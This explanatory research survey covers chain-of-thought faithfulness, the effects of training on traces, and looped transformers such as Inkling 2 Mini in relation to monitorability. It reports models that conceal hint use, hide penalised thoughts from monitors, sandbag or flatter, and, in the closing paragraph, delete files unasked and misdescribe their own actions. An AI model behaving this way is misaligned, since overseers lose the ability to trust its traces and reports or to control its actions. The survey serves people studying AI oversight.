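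The argument explains the main pattern in the 2023 experiments. The 175-billion-parameter model could answer most of the easy science questions immediately, and it barely used its reasoning on them. Models below 13 billion parameters couldn't use the reasoning well and larger ones needed it less, so reliance on it would peak in the middle. LogiQA is an exception, since the reasoning changed many answers without improving accuracy. In another possible exception, Bentham and colleagues found that Llama 2 relied on its reasoning most at 13 billion parameters for both two-digit and three-digit addition, though the peak should come at a smaller size for the easier sums. But they tested only three sizes, so they could easily have missed a shift.

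*Reasoning Theater* fits this argument well. R1 seems to have the answers to many recall questions at the start but works out the harder ones gradually, and the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation has to work out even the easy ones. The studies of single sentences are also compatible with the argument, because it applies to the whole calculation. If a model needs ten results to solve a problem and writes 144 sentences, many of those sentences can be unnecessary.

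The box-swapping results match the argument's prediction for puzzles with four or more swaps, but not for those with two. Qwen3-14B can solve 58% of the two-swap puzzles, or about 175 of the 300, without writing out steps. If it had used its unwritten tracking on those 175, it would have ignored the edit in all of them. But it failed to follow the edit in only about 8 of all 1,800 puzzles, so it must have relied on the written steps in nearly all the two-swap puzzles, including many it could have solved without them.

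Dhoot and colleagues found a similar pattern in whether models disclose their use of hints. Even when models could decode a hint without a trace, they followed it without mentioning it in at most 30% of cases. So a model may rely on its trace even when it could reach the right answer without it. This reliance is less dependable than that of a model that needs its trace, because further training could remove it without reducing accuracy.

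Small reasoning models probably need their traces to solve most of the math problems people give them. In He and colleagues' filler test, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost more than 50 points on MATH-500. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, as with the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, but the loss is probably too large for the format to explain all of it.

A trace can be incomplete even when the answer depends strongly on it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that cutting or altering the steps can't show that the model used only the written reasoning. In the box puzzle, the answer C D A B depends on the edited line, but the model may also have done other calculations internally that didn't affect the answer this time.

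## How training and reasoning effort change the faithfulness of traces

Training on final answers alone does not directly teach a model to describe its reasoning truthfully. In the few runs researchers have tracked, it made traces somewhat more informative at first and then had little further effect. Distilled models seem to depend on their traces more than other models do, but maze experiments suggest that a model can learn to write traces unrelated to its answers.

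### What a reward for the answer does to the text

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and half of its attempts include a check of the algebra. Attempts with the check are right 60% of the time, and attempts without it 40%. In a large group of attempts, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives attempts with the check an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.2 and the others −0.2, which makes the check more common.

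A sentence that is equally common in right and wrong attempts has an average advantage of zero, so training makes it more or less common only by chance. Sentences that admit to using a hint are usually like this, because following the hint may raise the reward but mentioning it doesn't. If a problem is so easy that every attempt succeeds, the group of attempts gives no training signal, so unnecessary working stays in the trace.

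In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans argue that answer-only rewards still do less harm to faithfulness than the reward models developers have mostly used to train ordinary chat models. A reward model is a network that scores the whole response, including any reasoning, by how much people would like it, and people may prefer a simple explanation to one full of backtracking. Chua and Evans also cite a finding that Claude 2's reward model scored responses that supported the user's opinion higher than correct ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations because they have no access to what caused the answer.

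Even R1's training had some influence on the wording of its traces. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (*Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, 2025) point out that DeepSeek added data and filtering steps to stop the traces from mixing English and Chinese, as R1-Zero's did.

### Disclosure during reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention hints in their traces. They also measured how disclosure changed during reinforcement learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that disclosure rose at first, then levelled off well short of the model disclosing every hint. Young describes another of their experiments, in which reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but the models mentioned this in their traces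 less than 2% of the time.

Young suggests that answer-only training "actively decouples" behaviour from stated reasoning. A simpler explanation is that disclosure stayed low because nothing in the reward encouraged it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. However, it seemed to decline late in training on one test, which measured whether a monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers).

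Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, attributed this decline to noise. By that stage, the prompts meant to cause sandbagging had almost no effect, so many wrong answers the test counted as sandbagging were ordinary mistakes, and their traces contained no sandbagging for the monitor to detect.

To fix this, they split each question's responses, 30 with the prompt and 30 without it. They used 18 of each to decide whether the prompt had a real effect, and the other 12 of each to score the monitor. After about step 600, too few questions showed a real effect for a reliable score. A hint test could show a false decline in the same way if a model becomes harder to influence during training.

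No study seems to have tracked hint disclosure during the training of a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters. *FaithRL* (2026) instead measures the share of reasoning steps that pass a faithfulness check, and finds that ordinary GRPO does not meaningfully improve it.

### Distilled and reinforcement-trained models

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three instruction-tuned models, three R1 distillations and two models trained with reinforcement learning, all with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school admission tests, graduate-level science and other subjects, both before writing any reasoning and after each step of it.

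The distilled models changed their first answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reinforcement-trained ones. A random first guess among four options would differ from the final answer 75% of the time, so the distilled models' first answers often seem to have been close to guesses. Their confidence in the final answer often jumped only near the end of the trace. The instruction-tuned models mostly kept their first answers and often matched the distilled models' accuracy.

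Part of the gap may come from the test itself. Boppana and colleagues suspected that forcing a small distilled model to answer early can make it look worse than it is. Both reinforcement-trained models also had 32 billion parameters. Many small reasoning models, including JustRL's first one, are distilled and then trained with reinforcement learning, so it is unclear which group they would resemble.

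Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted hints. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distillations, traces that never mentioned the hint still moved the model towards the hinted answer, step by step, so these models relied on their traces without disclosing the hint. In the reinforcement-trained models, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start, even when the trace mentioned using the hint. These models therefore sometimes disclosed the hint without relying on the trace to reach the answer.

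*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* instead concludes that reinforcement learning makes models depend more on their steps. On mathematics, it scores how much the answer depends on the steps at 91% for a model it calls R1-32B and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But DeepSeek's only 32-billion-parameter R1 model is distilled, so this comparison supports Lewis-Lim and colleagues' result for distilled models. Its comparison of two OpenAI models, o4-mini at 88% and GPT-5.4 at 9%, fits its conclusion better, although GPT-5.4 is newer and may need fewer written steps. In Xin's box puzzles, further training made little difference to how much Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters relied on their steps.

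*RFEval* comes closer to a controlled comparison because it tests versions of the same 7-billion-parameter models after different stages of training. It begins the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and lets the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must explain any change of position by naming a flaw in the earlier text. Its conclusion or answer must also differ from the one it gives without the flawed argument.

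| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitation | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score by 14 and 10 points. Applying it directly to the pretrained MiMo model lowered the score by less than a point, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower it this much.

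The score also penalises some good behaviour. A model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer fails under the paper's definition, because its conclusion hasn't changed. Training that makes a model better at recovering from mistakes could therefore lower its score. But the most common failure was an inconsistency after the flawed argument, such as switching to another answer without saying why. Such a switch may improve accuracy, but it leaves the reader with an argument for one answer followed by a different answer.

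### Solving a maze with another maze's trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether a trace has to be about the problem being solved. They trained models with 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the smallest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left. Each trace lists the cells A* considers and explores, so a program can check every step.

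They then shuffled the traces, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze. They trained separate models on mazes without loops and on mazes with randomly placed walls, using 500,000 examples of each. The last column shows results on cave-like mazes, which neither training set included.

| Training data | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
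| No loops, paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| No loops, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls, shuffled traces | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet they did better than the models trained on correct traces. This held for the random-wall mazes when the researchers repeated the training from different starting parameters.

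Even the models trained on correct traces could find a path without producing a valid search trace. Among solved random-wall mazes, 81% had a valid trace in the first run but only 59% in the second, though accuracy was slightly higher in the second run. The check is strict, since one formatting slip invalidates the whole trace.

GRPO then raised the random-wall model's accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Across all test mazes, the share of traces whose first error was exploring a cell the model had never listed as a candidate rose from 18% to 40%. Formatting errors became less common, so they don't explain the fall in validity. In the model trained on mazes without loops, GRPO improved accuracy and validity stayed at about 98%. Rewarding the answer can therefore make traces less valid, but doesn't always do so.

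One possible explanation is that the shuffled traces give the model more positions in which to compute, as the rows of dots did in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. Another is that they teach the model useful facts about grids during training, such as which cells are neighbours. Having the trained model answer without a trace would help separate the two, because it would keep any facts it had learned in training.

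These results show that a model can learn the form of a trace by imitation without using its content to find the answer. They may not apply to the small models people use, which start from pretraining on human text. The closest test is one that Valmeekam and colleagues ran on Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, which they fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the traces written as English sentences:

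| Fine-tuning data | No loops | No loops, long corridors | Cave-like | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Shuffled traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that their findings can carry over to pretrained models, since the model solved only 1.3% of the first group before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on paths alone worked about as well as fine-tuning with shuffled traces, or better, so the shuffled traces seem to have added nothing. Fine-tuning with correct traces helped a lot on the mazes with long corridors, and the model's traces were valid for all the ones it solved. On the cave-like mazes, though, it worked worse than fine-tuning without traces, so the benefit was limited to mazes fairly similar to those in training.

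Mazes also differ from mathematics in that the answer is a long list of cells, so the model can keep working out the route while it writes. The answer to an AIME problem is one number, so the model has to do most of the work before writing it.

Valmeekam and colleagues accept that traces can be meaningful and argue only that traces don't have to be meaningful to be useful. They advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring and recommend having an independent party check the model's answers. Such checks work well for a path through a maze, but they can't always reveal why a model gave an answer.

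### Training for faithfulness

One test of a trace is whether it helps a reader predict what the model would do if the question changed. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and its trace gives the applicant's low income as the reason. If the model still rejects the application when the income in the prompt is doubled, the trace was misleading. Hase and Potts base a training method on this test in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues more generally that developers can use such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them.

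A model can earn a reward meant to improve faithfulness without becoming more faithful. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when its behaviour depended on its written reasoning, but the reward increased neither faithfulness nor even that dependence. The paper suggests that disturbing the text changed the model's behaviour mainly by breaking the expected format, so the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of text, whatever its content. A fairer measure would compare the effect of removing the reasoning with the effect of replacing it with filler.

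*Why2Speak* also repeated its accuracy-only training with three random seeds. Those runs differed from one another more than models trained with different rewards did. This is a reason to be cautious about any comparison that uses one model per training method, including *RFEval*'s.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that the information needed for the answer passes through the trace instead of going directly from the question to the answer. The paper calls this a promising route to more faithful reasoning. This should make the answer depend more on the trace, but the trace could still give the wrong reason for why the model favoured one option.

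Other methods score each reasoning step. The method in *FaithRL* raised the share of steps that passed its check, while plain GRPO did not. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) presents a different method, also called FaithRL, for small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied text. It raised accuracy by 7.29% and faithfulness by 1.73% over the best alternative. Faithfulness here seems to mean consistency with the supplied text, so a trace could score well and still leave out a hint that decided the answer.

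All these rewards put direct pressure on the trace, which may teach a model to write traces that only look faithful. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising unwanted thoughts in a trace can teach a model to hide them. The company now aims to avoid strong direct pressure on traces, according to Guan and colleagues.

### Shorter traces and smaller models

Length limits may also make traces less faithful, as both Chua and Evans and OpenAI point out. VibeThinker-3B's length reward shows how this could happen, since it can favour the shorter of two correct answers however small the difference. If the two traces differ only in a sentence admitting that a hint decided the answer, the trace with the admission gets the lower reward. Most traces differ in many other ways, so the effect on any one sentence would be weak, but it would consistently favour leaving the admission out.

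A length reward might also remove text that had no effect on the answer, which would make the trace easier to read. Hu and colleagues greatly shortened traces without losing accuracy, which is compatible with either outcome.

In its 2025 study, OpenAI trained a series of models in which the largest used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It tested each model at several levels of reasoning effort. When two models were about equally capable, a smaller one that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned only briefly.

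The likely reason is that a larger model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers for each token it writes. Using the smaller model takes more compute and may slightly reduce capability, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability only on tasks similar to the training tasks. One of the middle-sized models also didn't fit the trend.

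This is encouraging for small reasoning models, but the "smaller" models here are small by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI notes that smaller models may also be worse at using their traces. More thinking time may not make a trace more informative if the model loses track while writing it, as the smallest models often did in the box puzzles.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint. This made the model easier to monitor, especially when its original reasoning was brief, and worked better when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up as well as its reply. The results are preliminary, but the method needs no retraining and uses extra compute only when someone wants to check an answer.

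## Compact models that reason inside their layers

The number of layers in an ordinary transformer limits how many sequential steps it can do before it produces a token. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, so it can do more steps without generating more text or storing more parameters. The drawback is that its trace may show less of the reasoning.

### One token's path through the loop

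Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped model that runs on a laptop, on 20 November 2026. Its 24 layers form four blocks of six, according to Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*. For each token, the model does the following:

1. Layers 1 to 6 run once and prepare the token's list of numbers for the loop.
2. Layers 7 to 18 run three times. Each pass starts from the numbers that the previous pass produced.
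3. Layers 19 to 24 run once, and their output determines the next token.

The token therefore goes through 6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48 layers, although the model stores only 24. The model keeps the whole list of numbers between passes, but has to reduce it to a single token when it writes a step down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes this reduction as a long-recognised bottleneck.

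The earlier task involves repeatedly squaring a number and adding the next one on a list. If each layer does one step, a model with 24 ordinary layers can do 24 steps, and the looped version can do 48. Looping suits this task because every step is the same, so the model can reuse the same weights, while an ordinary model has to learn the step separately in each layer. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the looped model would still have to write out intermediate results.

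### Memory and computation

Inkling 2 Mini is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports 26.4 billion parameters in total and 3.4 billion active for each token, or 5.4 billion if parameters are counted again each time they are reused. The two extra passes add 2 billion, so the looped layers use about 1 billion per pass. Looping doubles the number of layers a token goes through but increases computation with the weights by only 59%, because the other 2.4 billion active parameters still run once.

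Inkling 2 Mini's weights take up about 20 GB, mostly at four bits per parameter. A model with 48 separate layers of the same kind would need nearly twice as much. Even so, Inkling 2 Mini is small only in the computation it does per token, and it won't fit on a phone.

Looping doesn't necessarily save space in the attention cache. According to *Why build a bigger model when you can just loop twice* (aimodels-fyi, 2026), each extra pass multiplies both the delay and the size of the cache. If every pass stores its own keys and values, a 24-layer model that runs 48 layers needs as much cache as an ordinary 48-layer model. Inkling 2 Mini accepts up to a million tokens, but a Mac with 32 GB, the recommended minimum, may not have room for all of them, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*.

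### From Huginn to Inkling

Researchers in Tübingen, Maryland and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory showed with Huginn, a 2025 model, that looping could work in a language model trained at scale. During training, they picked the number of repeats at random from 1 to 64, favoring small numbers. The training required no worked solutions. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, the model beat several open models with twice as many parameters on GSM8K and MATH, though its scores weren't outstanding in absolute terms.

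Later looped language models include Ouro, which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and Nanbeige 4.2. Inkling 2 Mini combines looping with mixture-of-experts layers and distillation. Constantin reports that the lab removed two-thirds of the model's experts during training, then trained it further on a trillion tokens from a larger Inkling model. Its scores therefore can't be credited to looping alone.

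The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model also run a small network repeatedly, but they aren't language models. Developers train each one from scratch on one kind of puzzle, such as Sudoku or mazes. The model takes in a whole grid and returns a whole grid, so it can't read a question in words or answer questions about anything else.

### Loops compared with more layers

A looped model does more computation than an unlooped one with the same number of parameters, so outperforming it is a fairly easy test. Outperforming an unlooped model that does the same amount of computation is harder. A team from the Lamarr Institute, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Bonn ran both comparisons, as The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes. Their model had 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, and each layer learned when to stop repeating,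 up to three passes.

Together AI compared its looped model, Parcae, with a larger ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Thinking Machines compared looped and unlooped versions of its own design.

| Looped model | Unlooped model | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes | 12 layers | Number of layers | Looped model 22% better on mathematics |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes | 36 layers | Computation | Looped model 6.4% better on mathematics |
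| Parcae, 770 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | Training data | About the same quality |
| Inkling design | Same design without loops | Performance reached | Unlooped model cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation to run |

The comparison with the 36-layer model is the most informative, because the looped model did better with a third of the layers. But the percentages are relative, and a model this small, trained on 14 billion tokens, probably scores low on mathematics, so the 6.4% difference could amount to very few problems. The Inkling comparison is closer to practical use. If it holds up, a developer who expects to run a model a lot would easily recover the extra training cost.

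Outside measurements of Inkling 2 Mini are favourable but less informative about loops. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the model matched Qwen3.8 27B with a score of 20 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. It generated about 152,000 tokens per task, 38% more than the Qwen model, but used about 2.8 times less computation. Artificial Analysis estimates computation as active parameters times tokens, but multiplying its rounded published figures gives a difference of about 3.6 times, so the estimate must include something else.

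Inkling 2 Mini saves computation because it uses only a few experts per layer for each token, while Qwen3.8 27B uses all its parameters. Looping doesn't contribute to this saving, since it adds computation for each token. Loops may explain how Inkling reached the same score with so few active parameters, but the comparison can't separate their effect from those of distillation and training data.

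Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task and took 9 minutes, compared with $3.53 and 38 minutes for the Qwen model. But for someone who doesn't need to run the model on their own machine, GPT-6 Luna offers a better score (28) at $0.15 per task, about a quarter of Inkling 2 Mini's price.

### Looping a finished model

Developers could save a lot of work if they could loop an existing model without retraining it. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* tested a method for this from Chen and colleagues (2026). It picks a group of neighbouring layers and runs them K times, but each pass moves the model's state only part of the way:

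> x ← x + (1/K) · (g(x) − x)

Here x is the state, and g(x) is what the layers would turn it into. If one number in the state is 10 and the layers would change it to 14, then with K = 2 the first pass moves it to 12. The second pass starts from the new state and takes another half step. Without these smaller steps, the repeated layers tend to produce a state that the later layers can't use properly.

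Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and at most 1.1 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. Digisensus tried dozens of settings on Qwen3.8-27B and 34 on a 125-billion-parameter model, and none raised accuracy by more than chance could explain. The results are compatible, because the gain may shrink with model size. But MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, and Digisensus had the 27-billion-parameter model answer without a reasoning trace, so these tests could have missed a benefit for long calculations.

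### What loops don't improve

Extra passes give a model more computation but no new facts. In the 12-layer experiment, looping barely helped on questions about everyday knowledge, and scores fell slightly with more passes. Adding about 10 million parameters of trainable memory then improved scores on everyday knowledge by 2% and on mathematics by another 4.2%.

Thinking Machines found the same split in a research version of its model that can run with different numbers of loops. More loops improved its scores on tests that require following links or finding details in a long text, but not on AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA Verified, which test factual knowledge. The company recommends using search and other tools to supply the missing facts.

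This gives some support to Xu and colleagues' claim that reasoning takes up fewer parameters than knowledge. Unlike in the comparisons between VibeThinker-3B and its rivals, only the number of passes changes here, not the parameters or training, and reasoning improves but factual recall doesn't. However, this doesn't show how few parameters reasoning needs, and a model that loops still has to learn each step.

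### How much the model can do without writing

Thinking Machines used the variable-loop version to measure how much reasoning the model could do without writing out a reasoning trace. The company reports that the model's "no-CoT time horizon" rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three.

A time horizon, in METR's usual definition, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person rather than the model. If Thinking Machines follows that definition, the model with three passes, when it has to answer immediately, solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person about 37 seconds. The figure depends on which tasks the testers chose and how they timed people, so it isn't directly comparable with horizons for models that can use tools and write before answering.

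On a separate test of serial reasoning, the model's scores kept rising up to ten passes, although it had trained with at most five. It seems to have learned a step it can repeat, not just a routine for a fixed number of passes. Someone running the model can therefore increase its unwritten reasoning by setting a higher number of passes.

The written traces got shorter as the number of loops rose but stayed readable. Thinking Machines also found no upward trend in tests of agentic sabotage, which give a model a chance to secretly work against its task. Both findings are reassuring, but neither shows whether the traces are complete. A short, clear trace can leave out a hint that decided the answer, as the planted-hint tests on ordinary models showed. The sabotage result also can't show whether a monitor would catch sabotage in a model with more loops, because there is nothing for a monitor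 to catch when a model doesn't sabotage its task.

The developer ran all these tests, and iXBT's *20 ГБ и ноутбук* notes that they lack independent confirmation. According to kv.by, Hugging Face checked that the variable-loop version runs but didn't evaluate it in detail. That version is public, though, so others can repeat the tests. It is also unusually good for experiments because the same weights can run with one pass or three. A planted-hint test at each setting would show directly whether extra loops reduce disclosure.

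### Whether loops make oversight harder

Looping reduces how much of a long calculation a model has to write down, where a monitor could read it. Concern about this became prominent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers.

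OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a trace, as does starting from a pretrained model that predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better able to control what its trace contains. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect signs of monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their traces.

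The opposing argument is that a fixed number of loops adds only a fixed amount of unwritten reasoning. Inkling 2 Mini has to produce a token after three passes. Its 48 layers per token are also not unusual, since the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B has 64, according to Digisensus, and the much smaller MiniCPM5-2B has 42. Layer counts are only a rough guide to how much a model can work out in one run, but on this measure Inkling 2 Mini has less room for hidden sequential reasoning than a standard model with the same index score. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping is connected to the rumours that Astra hides its chain of thought.

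This limit depends on how the model uses its attention cache. If each pass reads only the cache entries from the same pass over earlier tokens, information never moves back to an earlier point in the loop, and the limit of 48 layers holds. But if the model saves memory by keeping only the third pass's entries, and every pass of the next token reads them, a result from the end of one token's loop could enter the beginning of the next token's loop. The chain of unwritten steps could then grow with every token, regardless of what the model writes. Keeping only the first pass's entries saves the same memory without this problem.

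Developers can also raise the limit by increasing the number of loops. A 24-layer model that ran its middle 12 layers ten times would put each token through 132 layers. The useful figure for oversight is therefore the longest calculation the finished model can do without writing out its steps, whether through loops or ordinary layers.

### Reading the states inside the loop

Unwritten reasoning would matter less if people could read a model's internal states. Each state is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, as Astral Codex Ten stresses, but the lists aren't random. Huginn's developers tracked how its states changed from pass to pass and found that they sometimes moved in circles when the model worked on mathematics. They take this as a sign that the model developed its own way of calculating. A monitor can't tell from this movement what the model is calculating or why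 it prefers an answer.

Researchers could extract more information by training probes, like the ones Boppana and colleagues used on R1, to predict the final answer from the model's state after each pass of a loop. With a variable-loop model, they could also stop after one, two or three passes and let the final layers produce an answer, to see when the answer changes. Both methods work best when researchers already know what to look for, since a probe trained to recognise four answer options won't reveal an unexpected plan.

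*Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model* (Paul, 2026) reports that the company hopes outside researchers will use its released models to develop better methods. In the meantime, according to kv.by, the company warns that the model may delete or overwrite files without asking and may describe its own actions inaccurately. For use as an agent, it recommends running the model in a sandbox, requiring confirmation before any potentially irreversible step, and limiting its number of steps, none of which relies on reading traces or internal states.
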